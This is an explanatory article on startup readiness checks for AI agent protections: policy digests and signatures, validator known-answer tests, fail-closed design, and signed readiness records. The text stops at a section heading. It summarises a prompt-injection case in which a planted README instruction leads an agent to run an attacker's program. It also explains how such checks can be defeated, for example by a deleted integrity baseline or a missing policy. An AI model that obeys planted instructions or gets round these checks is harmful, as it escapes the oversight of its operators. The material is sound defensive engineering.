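# Startup readiness checks for AI agents: testing policies, validators, sandboxes and network rules, and signing the result

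## What is a startup readiness check for an AI agent?

A startup readiness check, or startup check, is a test that a deployment runs on the protections around an AI agent before the agent accepts any work. An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. The protections sit outside the model and include rules about what the agent may do, components that inspect its actions, an isolated environment for the code it runs, and limits on its network connections. Once the tests finish, the deployment can sign a statement of what it loaded and which tests passed, called a readiness record, and keep it as evidence.

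Such a check is useful because these protections can fail unnoticed. A computer with faulty memory tends to crash, but an agent whose network limits never loaded keeps running, and may even run more smoothly because nothing blocks its requests.

### A coding agent and its protections

A company might use an agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent reads a bug report, searches the code, edits files, runs the tests and proposes a change. Its one powerful tool is a shell, which lets it run any command a person could type at a terminal.

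The company keeps a policy file of machine-readable rules that let the agent read and write inside the project folder but forbid it to open stored passwords or keys or to publish a release. A validator, a separate program, checks each command the model proposes and rejects those that break the rules. The remaining commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the sandbox's limits, which keep the commands from reaching the rest of the computer. Egress rules, which control outgoing network connections, let the sandbox connect only to the company's code server and a mirror of a public package library. A log on another machine records what the agent did.

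*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes an assistant much like this one. A user asks it to find a popular Python project and set it up. An attacker has planted an instruction in the project's README file for the AI to download and run a program from the attacker's site. The assistant reads the file, mistakes the instruction for part of its task, and runs the program through its shell. The survey attributes the failure to misplaced trust in retrieved text and to unchecked tool calls. Its general advice is to treat the model as an untrusted source of code and to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

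On that assumption, the company's safety depends almost entirely on the protections. The validator might reject the download, the egress rules should block the attacker's site, and the sandbox should confine whatever runs anyway. But any of them could be missing on a given morning. An engineer might rename the policy file, so that the validator starts with no rules. An update to the host might remove a feature that the sandbox needs, so that the launcher falls back to running commands directly. Someone might open the network to debug a failed installation and forget to close it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also mention the insider who switches off logging or sandboxing to make a later attack easier.

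### Digests, signatures and attestations

A readiness record depends on a few ideas from cryptography. One is the digest, or hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the policy file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. An operator can therefore check whether the agent loaded the approved policy by comparing the digest of the loaded file with that of the approved one.

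A digest cannot show who made a statement, because computing one takes no secret. If the coding agent's log contains a line with the policy's digest and the words "all checks passed", anyone able to write to the log could have put it there. An intruder who edited the policy could also compute the new version's digest and replace the old one with it, and the comparison would succeed. The comparison detects the edit only if the expected digest comes from somewhere the intruder cannot alter.

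A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a key. The signer has two mathematically related keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. To sign a message, a program typically computes the message's digest and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the message and the key, and the check fails if the message was altered after signing. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with control of the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show whose key it is, which the reader has to learn from another source, or that the statement is true. Dehghantanha and Homayoun make the point about truth for signed documents in an agent's reference library, and it also applies to readiness records, because a program with a bug can sign a false statement.

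An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software or a running system. For example, a deployment might sign the statement "This machine loaded the policy with this digest at nine o'clock, and these checks passed." A readiness record is an attestation about an agent's protections at startup.

### The recommendation and its basis

The proposal to do this for AI agents is in Appendix B.2 of the same survey, in a list of practices for running agents securely. It begins, "On boot, self-test policy loading, validators, sandbox settings, logging, and egress rules." Under the proposal, the operator also writes a signed readiness record to the audit log, with contents such as the hash of the policy, the list of tools and the decoding parameters, which control how the model picks each next word.

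Those two sentences are the survey's only advice on startup checks. The advice seems sensible, but it is a checklist entry with no implementation and no experiment to measure whether such a check catches anything. Dehghantanha and Homayoun worked from literature published between 2023 and 2025, and they leave wider empirical testing of the survey's controls, in real deployments with several agents, to future work. The entry also omits how to test a validator or a network rule, what counts as a pass, who should hold the signing key, and what should happen when a test fails. A shorter deployment checklist at the end of the appendix doesn't include startup checks.

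The same appendix of the survey also recommends testing before launch, with simulated attacks and a measured rate of unsafe actions. These tests show how well the protections work in the tested configuration. A startup check is narrower and confirms, on every boot, that the protections that did well before launch are in place. Appendix A, which covers defenses, recommends keeping append-only logs on a separate machine, where neither the agent nor its tools can modify them. A readiness record needs the same protection, because a record that the agent could delete or replace would be poor evidence about the agent.

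### Older self-tests

Computers tested themselves at startup long before AI agents existed. When someone switches on a personal computer, its firmware runs a power-on self-test, which puts the hardware into a known initial state and checks for faulty components, such as memory or the keyboard controller. The firmware starts the program that loads the operating system only if the test succeeds. A failure may be reported on the screen or, if the display is broken, through a sequence of beeps or flashes. IBM's early PCs also sent out a numeric code at stages of the test (the 1984 PC/AT issued one just before measuring its extended memory), so a technician with a plug-in card could see how far the test had got on a machine that failed to start.

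Cryptographic modules are closer to the agent's case, because they can also fail silently. A cryptographic module is the software or hardware that encrypts, signs and computes digests for other programs, and FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for it. The security policy that OpenSSL (2023) published for version 3.1.2 of its open-source library describes what one such module does each time it loads. The module first runs a known-answer test on its keyed-digest function, which means giving the function a fixed input and comparing the output with a result worked out in advance. It tests this function first because it then uses it to compute a keyed digest of its entire program file, which it compares with a reference value in a configuration file. It also runs known-answer tests on its routines for encryption, decryption, signatures, digests and key derivation. Other programs can't use the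 module's cryptography until all of these tests succeed. If one fails, the module enters an error state in which it offers no services and answers every request with an error code, and the operator has to reload it to recover.

According to OpenSSL's manual page *OSSL_PROVIDER-FIPS*, validations under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, allowed a module to run its self-tests just once, whereas FIPS 140-3 requires them at every startup. NIST, the US standards institute, set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving FIPS 140-2 validations to a historical list, though existing systems may go on using those modules. Agents should follow the stricter rule, because a pass from last month is no evidence about a policy file that somebody edited yesterday. The manual page also describes a way to force any self-test to fail, so that a developer can confirm that the module responds correctly.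 A startup check for an agent could include the same feature, since a check that has always passed may be unable to detect a problem.

Even here, people have disagreed about what it means to stop. The ISO 19790 standard forbids a module in an error state to perform cryptographic operations or output data. According to a patch note in AlmaLinux's copy of the OpenSSL package, two functions that process further data in a digest or encryption operation did not check for the error state. The library's developers and their certification laboratory considered such checks unnecessary. The packagers' own laboratory disagreed, so the packagers added the checks as a stopgap while they waited for an official answer. The equivalent question for an agent is whether work already in progress must stop when a protection fails.

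Testing refusals has also proved difficult. An April 2025 entry in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a running list of changes to the official guidance, turns one self-test requirement for newer, quantum-resistant algorithms from a "shall" into a "should". It cites challenges in testing all the rejection paths, the branches of a program that handle invalid input. Those branches are a small part of a cryptographic module's job, but rejection is most of what a validator or a set of egress rules does, so a startup check that skipped it would leave their main function untested.

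The nearest practice in everyday operations comes from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, which are packaged programs kept partly separate from one another. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* explains that a program called the kubelet tests each container by running a command inside it, opening a network connection to it, or sending it a request and checking the status of the reply. A startup probe tests whether the application has started, and other probes wait until it succeeds. After repeated failures (by default three in a row, ten seconds apart), the kubelet kills the container, and a restart policy determines what happens next. A readiness probe tests whether the container can take requests, and it repeats for as long as the container runs. If it fails, Kubernetes stops sending traffic to the container but leaves it running.

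An operator could build a startup check for the coding agent with Kubernetes probes, using a probe command that succeeds only if every protection passes. However, some of the defaults are poorly suited to a security check. If nobody defines a probe, Kubernetes counts the result as a success, so a deployment that loses its check in a configuration change looks the same as one that passed. If a probe makes a web request and is redirected to a different host, Kubernetes also counts that as a success, with a warning in the event log. A failed readiness probe cuts off only incoming traffic, so an agent that fetches its own tasks from a queue would keep working. These choices are reasonable for keeping a website available, which is what the probes are for, but a security check should count a missing result as a failure.

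### Installed, loaded and enforced

The coding agent would pass an ordinary readiness probe even with its sandbox off and its network unrestricted, so a healthy container doesn't mean the agent is confined. To address confinement, a startup check has to support more specific claims. People easily confuse three of these, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim a readiness check can make is that a protection is installed. This means that the right version of the validator is on the disk and the policy file is in its folder. A list of files and their digests can establish this, but it can't show whether the validator is running or whether anything reads the policy file.

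A stronger claim is that the protection is loaded with the intended settings. For a validator, this means that it is running and that the rules in its memory came from the approved policy, not from a stale copy or a built-in default. The evidence has to come from the running program or from whatever started it. Hashing the policy file on disk is not enough, because the validator may have read a different file, or read this one before somebody changed it.

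The most important claim is that the protection is enforced, meaning that it blocks what it should. Correct settings do not guarantee this. The egress rules might cover only IPv4 while the machine can also connect over IPv6, or a newly added tool might bypass a validator whose rules are correct. The direct way to find out is a negative test, which tries something that should be blocked, such as a connection to a site that is not on the allowed list or a harmless command that the policy forbids. The check also needs a positive test, which tries something that should succeed, because when the network is down every forbidden connection fails and the egress rules appear to work.

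Passing a check at one level does not prove that the other levels work, even if the check that passed was at the highest level. For example, an old rule on the host machine may block a test connection from the sandbox even though the intended egress rules never loaded. If someone later removes that rule while cleaning up the host, nothing will block the connection. A few blocked attempts also don't prove that every other forbidden attempt would fail.

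The recommendation's wording does not make these distinctions clear. "Policy loading" plainly concerns what the agent has loaded, but an operator could claim to have tested "validators" after confirming only that the program exists. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's examples for the record do not resolve the ambiguity, because a policy hash, a tool list and decoding parameters all describe configuration, not the result of attempting a forbidden action.

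## How can an agent show that the intended policy is in force?

Before an approved policy takes effect, software on the agent's machine fetches the file, checks its signature, parses it, merges it with other settings and activates the result. A policy engine, the program that applies the rules, then evaluates each action the agent proposes. Any of these six steps can go wrong without stopping the agent, which then runs with weaker rules or none. The best evidence that the intended policy is in force therefore comes from the end of the process, from the rules in the running engine's memory and the decisions the engine makes. Checks at the earlier steps mostly help to locate a fault.

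### Fetching a policy and checking its signature

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that companies run beside their applications. The coding agent's validator could send OPA each proposed command and reject the ones that OPA's rules forbid. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, OPA can download its rules from a server in a bundle, a compressed archive of policy files and the data they use, and it checks for updates while it runs. An operator can also have OPA save each activated bundle to disk, so that it can load the saved copy if the server is unreachable when it next starts.

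The saved copy of the policy keeps the agent working through an outage, but it may be weeks old. If a firewall change cut the machine off from the policy server, the agent would seem to work normally while following outdated rules. So a startup check has to establish which version of the policy loaded, not just that a policy loaded.

A signed bundle includes a file that lists the other files with their digests, and the publisher signs this list. OPA checks the signature with a public key that the operator supplied separately, checks that the list matches the archive's contents, and recomputes each digest. If any check fails, OPA keeps the bundle it already had and records the error in its log and status reports.

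OPA skips these checks if its configuration doesn't require a signature and the bundle has none. If only one of the two is missing, it rejects the bundle. An engineer who deletes the signing settings while debugging will get an error, because the bundles on the server are still signed. But an intruder who can change both the configuration and the bundle can remove the settings and the signature without causing an error. A startup check can test for this by running a second copy of OPA with the same configuration and confirming that it rejects an unsigned bundle.

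### Old policies with valid signatures

A signature normally stays valid after the publisher replaces the policy. Suppose version 41 of the coding agent's policy allowed connections to a public package site, mirror.example.org, and version 42 removed that permission. In a rollback attack, an intruder who can't forge a signature can still put version 41 back on the server, and its signature will pass. An administrator could do the same by accident when restoring the server from a backup.

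The usual defense against loading an outdated policy is a version number that only increases. The publisher signs the number along with the policy, so nobody can relabel version 41 as version 43. The program that loads the policy remembers the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. If version 42 is faulty, the publisher has to reissue the old rules as version 43.

The loader must keep the remembered policy version number across restarts, in a place where the agent can't write. Many agents run in containers that start fresh each time, so a new container would accept an older policy, such as version 41. The operator can solve this by having the system that creates the container pass in a minimum version at launch, or by giving each policy an expiry date.

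The standard signature check in Open Policy Agent (OPA) does not reject an old bundle if its signature is valid. A bundle can carry a revision, which is an identifying string such as a Git commit hash, but OPA's verification steps do not compare it with an earlier revision. A signature can also include its creation time, but OPA ignores this during verification. An operator could still add protection against old bundles, because the signature covers the file that contains the revision. The publisher would number revisions in increasing order, and the startup check would compare the active revision with the minimum allowed. OPA also accepts custom verification code, which could reject an old bundle before it activates.

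### Parsing errors

Policies are often written in JSON, a text format in which one misplaced comma makes the whole file invalid. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses JSON files for settings such as which commands it may run without asking and which files it can't read. If a developer breaks one of these files, Claude Code shows a dialog at the start of an interactive session. In a non-interactive run, where nobody would see a dialog, it usually skips the broken file or value and continues with the rest, according to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*. Unattended agents are therefore the most likely to lose a rule without anyone noticing.

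An organization can deploy managed settings for Claude Code to all its developers. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that Claude Code drops invalid entries in these settings, reports them and keeps enforcing the others. For some keys, it applies a stricter value until somebody fixes the mistake. For example, it treats an invalid list of permitted MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) as empty and admits none. It ignores an invalid minimum version for Claude Code itself, so that a bad update can't lock everyone out. But a managed file that isn't valid JSON contributes no settings at all, so a missing bracket can remove a restriction that Claude Code would have made stricter if only the value had been invalid.

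GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, has had a similar problem. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, by the consultancy Convective, reports that GitHub released a validator for Copilot's managed settings on 25 September 2026. It quotes GitHub's reason, which is that malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced." GitHub's validator inspects a settings file, whereas the coding agent's validator inspects commands. Unsupported settings are probably harder to spot than malformed JSON, since a file with a misspelled key can be valid JSON and still restrict nothing.

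A valid policy file may not have loaded, so Convective recommends starting a new session after every policy change and checking which rules the agent has loaded.

### Why a file's digest is not enough

Agents combine settings from several places, so even a valid file from the right source may not determine what the agent can do. The effective policy is the full set of rules that results, including the program's defaults for anything no file sets. It can change even when the digest of every file stays the same.

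Claude Code has five levels of settings, from highest to lowest: the organization's managed settings, settings on the command line, the developer's personal file for one project, the project's shared file, and the developer's general file. For most settings, the value from the highest level applies. Lists combine across levels, so a project can add to the commands that the developer lets run without approval, though these additions apply only after the developer marks the folder as trusted. For a few security settings, a stricter value from a lower level overrides even the organization's. Environment variables fall outside the five levels, and each follows its own rule.

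The rules for which settings file takes precedence also change between versions. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, and the setting allowUnsandboxedCommands determines whether the model may retry a failed command outside it, subject to the usual approvals. According to Anthropic, if a developer's general file set this to false and a project's file set it to true, the project's value prevailed before version 2.1.285, and the developer's stricter value has prevailed since. The older behavior followed the ordinary order of precedence, so it may not have looked like a fault. But two machines with identical files, and therefore identical digests, could have been running different versions, and only the one with the older version would have allowed the retry.

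Managed settings can also conflict with one another, because an organization can deliver them through a vendor's server, device-management software, or a file on each machine. Claude Code ranks these sources in that order. By default, it uses the highest-ranked source that sets any policy key and ignores most of what the others contain, without a warning. Copilot has the same three sources but ranks device management above the server, and it applies only the highest-ranked source in use.

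A company that uses both Copilot and Claude Code could easily get this wrong. If it put a strict policy in its device-management software and one harmless preference on each vendor's server, Copilot would apply the strict policy, but Claude Code would use the server's settings and ignore most of the strict policy.

Copilot may leave no policy file on the machine to hash, because it fetches the server's settings each time a user signs in, holds them in memory and refreshes them hourly (GitHub, *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available*). Since August 2026, an enterprise has also been able to mark a setting as overridable, so that a team's own value replaces the enterprise's. For example, a team can stop managing the control against bypassing approval prompts (GitHub, 2026). That control applies in GitHub's interactive clients but not in the Copilot cloud agent. One enterprise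 file can therefore produce several effective policies, and the startup check needs an approved digest for each.

To compute such a digest, an operator first needs the merged rules, which aren't always easy to get. Claude Code's status command lists the settings files it loaded and, in recent versions, the managed sources it skipped, but not which file supplied each value. A separate program that repeats the merge can get a different result. The helper for resolving settings in Anthropic's developer kit always reads the developer's project file from the starting directory, while Claude Code usually reads it from the repository root. If the agent starts in a subfolder, a digest of the helper's output might describe a policy that the agent isn't using.

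### Activation and the empty policy engine

A policy can reach the machine intact and still not be active. The basic health check in Open Policy Agent (OPA) runs a simple built-in query, so it can succeed when no bundle has loaded. OPA's *REST API Reference* documents a stricter check, which returns an error until every configured bundle has activated. After that, failed updates don't affect the result. An OPA instance with no bundles configured would also pass, since it has nothing to activate. A startup check should therefore also confirm that the expected bundle appears in the status report, which names the active revision of each bundle.

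If the coding agent's validator requests a decision before any bundle has loaded, OPA returns HTTP status 200 (success) with no result. Policies often include a default of "deny" for cases that no rule covers, but that default is part of the missing bundle. The validator then blocks every command if it requires an explicit "true", or allows every command if it blocks only on an explicit "false". The same happens when someone renames a policy and the validator keeps requesting the old name.

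An operator can make OPA's readiness check fail closed by writing a readiness rule in OPA's policy language. The corresponding health check returns an error if the rule is false or missing. If the rule is inside the bundle, the check therefore fails whenever OPA hasn't loaded the bundle.

The digest of an effective policy should cover the data the policy uses as well as its rules. OPA accepts partial updates that change its data but not its rules. It doesn't support signatures on these updates, and an update with an empty list of changes erases all the data in OPA's memory. A rule that blocks every host on a list would then block nothing, although the policy's text and the digest of that text would not change.

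### A worked example

Suppose the company's policy for the coding agent is a short JSON file:

```
{
  "version": 42,
  "shell":   {"deny": ["publish-release"]},
  "network": {"allow": ["code.example.com", "packages.example.com"]}
}
```

During a debugging session, someone added a project file that allows one more host, paste.example.net. The agent's software combines lists, so all three hosts are now allowed. The company's file hasn't changed, and its digest still matches the approved one.

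The startup check takes the merged policy and writes it in a fixed serialization, a single agreed way of turning the same settings into the same bytes. Here the rules for the serialization are to sort the keys alphabetically and leave out unnecessary spaces:

```
{"network":{"allow":["code.example.com","packages.example.com","paste.example.net"]},"shell":{"deny":["publish-release"]},"version":42}
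```

Without a fixed serialization, a harmless difference in spacing or key order would change the digest and raise a false alarm. For JSON files in signed bundles, OPA similarly sorts the fields of every object before it computes the digest. The check could also sort the list of allowed hosts, since its order makes no difference. But order matters in Claude Code's list of fallback models, so sorting it would hide a real change.

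The check then computes the SHA-256 digest of this line and compares it with the approved digest. The release process computed the approved digest earlier by merging the approved settings the same way, with the same version of the agent's software, and stored it where the agent can't write. The approved line has only two hosts, so the digests differ and the agent doesn't start.

Once someone deletes the stray file, the digests match. The check then requests two decisions from the policy engine. These work like the known-answer tests in a cryptographic module. The engine must return "allow" for a connection to packages.example.com and "deny" for one to mirror.example.org. An engine that denies everything fails the first test, and one that allows everything fails the second. An engine without a policy fails both, provided that the check requires an explicit answer.

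The check uses mirror.example.org because version 41 allowed it. An engine still using version 41 therefore gives the wrong answer, even if the digest came from a correct copy of version 42 elsewhere in memory. A host that no version ever allowed would be a weaker test, because version 41 would deny it too. With OPA, the check can also request provenance information with each decision, and OPA then includes the revisions of its active bundles in the reply.

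The digest and the decisions detect different faults. Neither of the two requests involves paste.example.net, so the decisions alone would have missed the extra host. The digest covers every rule but can't show that the engine applies them. Where possible, the check should compute the digest from the policies and data in the engine's memory, which OPA can list. It should also send its requests by the same route as the validator, because otherwise it may be testing a working engine that the validator never uses.

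### Comparing the agent with its registered definition

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a similar comparison for the agent itself. An organization records a digest of the agent's definition when it registers the agent. At the start of each task, before the agent takes a step, a policy engine recomputes the digest from the running definition and rejects the agent if the two differ. An organization that revises a prompt or adds a tool has to register the agent again, which retires the old digest. The check is meant to detect self-modification, since an agent that can run code might rewrite its own prompts or give itself new tools.

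In this framework every rule returns a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the proposed action would violate it. The agent-integrity rule returns 1 if the digests differ and 0 if they match. For rules that return p₁ to pₙ, the engine computes the probability of at least one violation as

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If any rule returns 1, v equals 1 regardless of what the others return, so good scores on other rules can't offset a changed definition.

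The proposal is conceptual, and Kaptein and colleagues report no implementation or experiments. The digest covers the agent's definition but not the merged policy, though an organization could register a digest of the merged policy in the same way.

When no rules have loaded, the product in the formula has no factors and equals 1 by convention, so v is 0 and the engine rates every action as safe. The agent-integrity rule would also be missing, so it couldn't flag the problem. A program outside the engine therefore has to check that the expected rules have loaded and refuse to start the agent if they haven't.

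## How can an agent show that its validators work and are not merely installed?

An approved policy has no effect unless a validator applies it to the agent's tool calls. A validator can be installed and running while the agent's commands go straight to the shell. The best evidence that it works comes from known-answer tests, in which the startup check sends a few tool calls along the normal route and observes which get through. Confirming that the validator's code exists is much easier but is much weaker evidence, as the checks in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit illustrate.

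### Checking for the right components

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026) describes the toolkit as open-source security software for AI agents. A developer adds it to an agent's application, where its policy engine allows or denies each tool call and its audit log records the decision. It could serve as the coding agent's validator. The package was at version 4.1.0 in June 2026. Microsoft's *Agent Governance* labels that version a public preview, so details may change.

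Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation* explains the toolkit's verifier. In its basic mode, the verifier uses a table that lists ten controls, each with a Python module and a component the module should contain. For the logging control, it imports `agentmesh.governance.audit` and counts the control as present if something called `AuditChain` exists there. The verifier doesn't run the component, so an empty class with the right name would pass.

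The verifier converts the percentage of controls present into a grade, from A for 90% or more down to F for less than 60%. An installation with nine of the ten controls, missing only AuditChain, would therefore get an A. The verification command would still return an error code because a control is missing, but one of Microsoft's sample deployment scripts relies on the grade. It blocks deployment at D or F, requests a review at B or C, and allows deployment at A.

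The ten controls use the numbering from a list of the main security risks for agents, which OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, published in December 2025. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what the numbers mean. In its overview of the OWASP risks, number five is unexpected code execution, which the toolkit addresses by isolating running code. In the verifier's table, number five is "Trust Boundary Violation", and the verifier checks for a component called CardRegistry. None of the ten components in the table isolates code. A coding agent could therefore score ten out of ten without code isolation, the part of the toolkit that matters most when an agent runs commands. The table may be out of date, but it still determines the score.

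Microsoft states clearly that the verifier's basic mode checks only that components are installed. Readers can easily miss this limit, because the verifier can also produce a badge reading "governance 100%" for a project's front page, and Microsoft's *Agent Compliance* introduces the grade as a check of "governance coverage".

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a case in which a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load any policy files. With no policies, the engine allows every action by default, and a dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". The agent would also get an A in basic mode, since all the components are there. Microsoft credits the finding to outside testers at Periculo. In May 2026 it was still building a startup warning for this case, and it advised operators to use a mode that denies any action not explicitly allowed by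 a rule.

### Loaded policies and unmodified code

In evidence mode, the verifier reads a manifest file in which the running deployment lists its loaded policy files, deny rules or deny-by-default setting, registered tools, audit settings, identity and package versions. With the --strict option, the command fails if this evidence is missing or weak.

Evidence mode supports the claim that the policy is loaded, if the manifest is accurate. It would probably catch the developer who forgot the policy files, since the manifest would list none. But the verifier relies entirely on the deployment's own description. If the deployment copied its list of policies from a configuration file instead of the engine's memory, the manifest could name a policy that never loaded. Even an accurate manifest could list both a rule against publish-release and a shell tool whose calls never reach the policy engine,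 and the rule wouldn't apply to those calls.

The toolkit's integrity check is meant to detect tampering with the code that applies the policy. Microsoft's example is an edit that makes the function PolicyEngine.evaluate always return "allow". The check computes SHA-256 digests of the source files of 15 modules and of the compiled code of four critical functions, including PolicyEngine.evaluate and the function that adds entries to the audit log. It then compares the digests with a baseline that the operator generated from a trusted copy.

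Digests of compiled functions can reveal monkey-patching, in which a program replaces a function in memory without changing the file on disk, but only if the check runs inside the agent's own process. A separate command would miss the replacement because it imports a fresh copy of the modules and computes the digests from that copy.

The integrity check is good evidence that the right code is installed, if the baseline is trusted. When it runs inside the agent's process, it also shows that the four functions loaded unmodified. It doesn't cover the policy files. The 15 modules it covers also don't include the integrity checker, so an intruder could edit the checker to report success. By contrast, the self-test in OpenSSL's cryptographic module covers the module's entire program file.

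The baseline needs as much protection as the code. If the operator supplies no baseline, the check passes as long as the modules import and their source files exist. More seriously, when Microsoft's sample pipeline finds no baseline, it prints a warning, generates one from the code present, and records the integrity check as passed. An intruder could edit PolicyEngine.evaluate, delete the baseline, and still pass the check, and later runs would accept the edited code as correct. In a container that always starts without the file, the pipeline would create a new baseline on every boot and never compare the code with an earlier baseline. A startup check should treat a missing baseline as a failure.

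Microsoft describes the verifier's output as a signed attestation, but the sample record contains a SHA-256 hash of its contents and no signature or key identifier. Other parts of the toolkit do use digital signatures, for example on messages between agents. An operator who wants a signed readiness record should plan to sign the verifier's output separately.

None of these modes involves attempting a forbidden action, so none is evidence that the policy is enforced. The toolkit's conformance tests come closer to showing enforcement. Even the lowest of the three levels in Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* requires the software to intercept every tool call before it runs and to deny the call if evaluating the policy causes an error. Developers run the tests on the source code with pytest, a Python testing tool. Microsoft also offers checks that run when a developer commits a change and can find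 conflicting rules before a policy reaches any agent.

Passing a conformance test shows that the software can block a forbidden call, but a company still has to connect the software to its own agent. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that Microsoft designed the toolkit to work with any agent framework. Each deployment therefore depends on an adapter that passes the framework's tool calls to the policy engine. If an engineer later adds a tool that bypasses the adapter, the software will still pass the conformance test.

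### Four tests for the coding agent's validator

To run a command, the coding agent's model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The agent's software parses this text, and an adapter passes the result to the validator. If the validator allows the call, a dispatcher sends it to the shell. A test that calls the validator directly skips the adapter and the dispatcher, the places where a working validator is most likely to be disconnected.

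The startup check should therefore insert a scripted tool call where the model's output normally enters. A real model might decline to propose a forbidden command, and the result would look as if the validator had blocked it. At the other end, the check replaces the shell with a stub, a small program that accepts and records any command but runs nothing. Between these two points, the check uses the same software that will handle real work.

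| Test | What the check sends | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Valid call | A command to run the project's tests | The stub receives the command once, unchanged |
| Forbidden call | The command publish-release | The validator returns an explicit denial, and the stub receives nothing |
| Malformed call | publish-release inside a list, where the tool expects plain text | The agent's software or the validator rejects the call, and the stub receives nothing |
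| Validator failure | The valid command again, while the validator is stopped or too slow to answer | The agent's software reports an error, and the stub receives nothing |

The valid call is the positive test, and the others are negative tests. The stub should record the full command, not just that a call arrived, because some policy engines can change a call as well as allow or deny it. Microsoft's conformance rules, for example, include MODIFY among the five decisions an engine may return.

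The stub accepts any call, which is useful for testing the forbidden one. With the real shell, publish-release might fail because it wasn't installed or because the sandbox stopped it, and the test would wrongly attribute the failure to the validator. With the stub, the call succeeds unless something earlier in the route blocks it. The explicit denial then confirms that the validator blocked it.

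The malformed call tests whether two programs interpret the same input differently, a common weakness. A validator that searches for the text "publish-release" may find no match when its input is a list, and so allow the call. If the shell tool then turns the list into a command, it runs what the policy forbids. Other malformed calls worth trying include one with a missing field and one that repeats a field, since some programs use the first value and others the last.

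The failure test uses a valid command because a forbidden one might be rejected for a reason unrelated to the validator being down. For instance, the agent's software might keep a list of recently denied calls and reject publish-release because it is on that list. If the valid command reaches the stub while the validator is down, the agent fails open, meaning it continues without the validator's checks.

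A crash and a timeout need separate tests, because different code usually handles them. To test a crash, the startup program can stop the validator's process and send the command. To test a timeout, it can delay the validator's answer for longer than the agent's software will wait, such as five seconds when the limit is two. A special setting could cause the delay, much as OpenSSL lets developers force a self-test to fail, but the agent must not be able to change the setting. After these tests, the check restarts the validator and repeats the valid and forbidden calls, because the restarted validator will handle the real work.

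Microsoft says the toolkit's engine denies access when an error occurs during policy evaluation. That is the right behavior, but a crashed engine can't deny anything, so the adapter has to treat the lack of an answer as a denial. Its developers may never have tested this. If a validator instead runs as a library inside the agent's process, the surrounding code may catch an error from the validator, log it and run the command anyway.

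The check should repeat the valid and forbidden calls for every tool the agent can use, because an engineer can connect the shell to the validator and forget the tool that edits files. The list of tools should come from the running agent, so that the check fails if a new tool has no test. Microsoft reports less than 0.1 milliseconds per decision for its policy engine alone, so a hundred calls would add little to the startup time. The timeout test would probably take longer than all the others together.

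A stub also makes the test slightly different from real operation. If the agent's software connects to the stub by one route and the real shell by another, the test provides no evidence about the shell. The stub should therefore replace as little as possible, ideally just the final step that starts a command. The operator can also use a canary command, a harmless program that writes a marker file and that the policy forbids. The check tries to run the canary through the real shell tool, then confirms that the marker file doesn't exist. Someone must first run the canary directly to make sure it can create the file. The canary check tests the complete route, but only for a rule written for the test.

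### Finding the blocked call in the log

A denial in the audit log doesn't prove that the command was blocked. Microsoft explains that the toolkit's log records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but not what happened afterward. If an adapter received a denial and ran the command anyway, the log would still look correct, but the stub's record would show that the command ran.

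The check should still look for the denial in the log, because an agent whose log has stopped working leaves no evidence of later attempts. The toolkit makes this fairly easy. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* defines an event called TOOL_CALL_BLOCKED, and Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* includes code that reacts to each such event and receives the tool's name, the agent's identifier and the reason. If the startup check gives its test session a random identifier, it can search for that identifier on the separate machine that stores the log, so an entry from an earlier test can't produce a pass.

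The search has to allow for delays because, under Microsoft's specification, a background thread exports events every two seconds by default, or sooner if 100 have accumulated, though the check can force an immediate export. The specification also forbids the logging code from raising an error in the program that called it. If the log's destination is unreachable, the agent keeps working while events collect in a queue. Once the queue is full, at 1,024 events by default, new events replace the oldest. After five failed exports in a row, the software stops trying for a minute. These rules keep a logging fault from slowing the agent down, but the agent also won't notice the fault, so only a test that reads the entry at its destination can confirm that logging works.

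### Validators that use a classifier

A fixed-rule validator applies explicit rules, such as "deny publish-release", and always gives the same answer for the same input and policy. Microsoft's toolkit works this way, but it doesn't detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Microsoft recommends combining it with separate filters for a model's inputs and outputs, such as Azure AI Content Safety or Llama Guard. Such filters often use a classifier, a trained model that estimates how likely text is to be harmful. For example, the coding agent could use a classifier to screen README files for planted instructions and reject any file that scores above a chosen threshold.

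Known-answer tests work for classifiers too, but the inputs should score far from the threshold. A change of hardware or numerical precision can shift a score slightly, so an input close to the threshold might pass on one machine and fail on another. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. Before launch, the company could pick a README with an obvious planted instruction that scores 0.99 and an ordinary one that scores 0.02. At startup, the check would require both scores to be within 0.05 of these values and confirm that the agent's software rejects the first file and accepts the second. If an operator had loaded the wrong model by mistake, the check would probably fail because the scores would differ. It would also fail if the operator had set the threshold to 1, because the software would accept the file with the planted instruction.

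The check should also include a long file with the planted instruction at the end. Classifiers accept a limited amount of text at once, and the surrounding software may cut off the rest without reporting an error. A short test file would not reveal this fault.

### How much a run of successes proves

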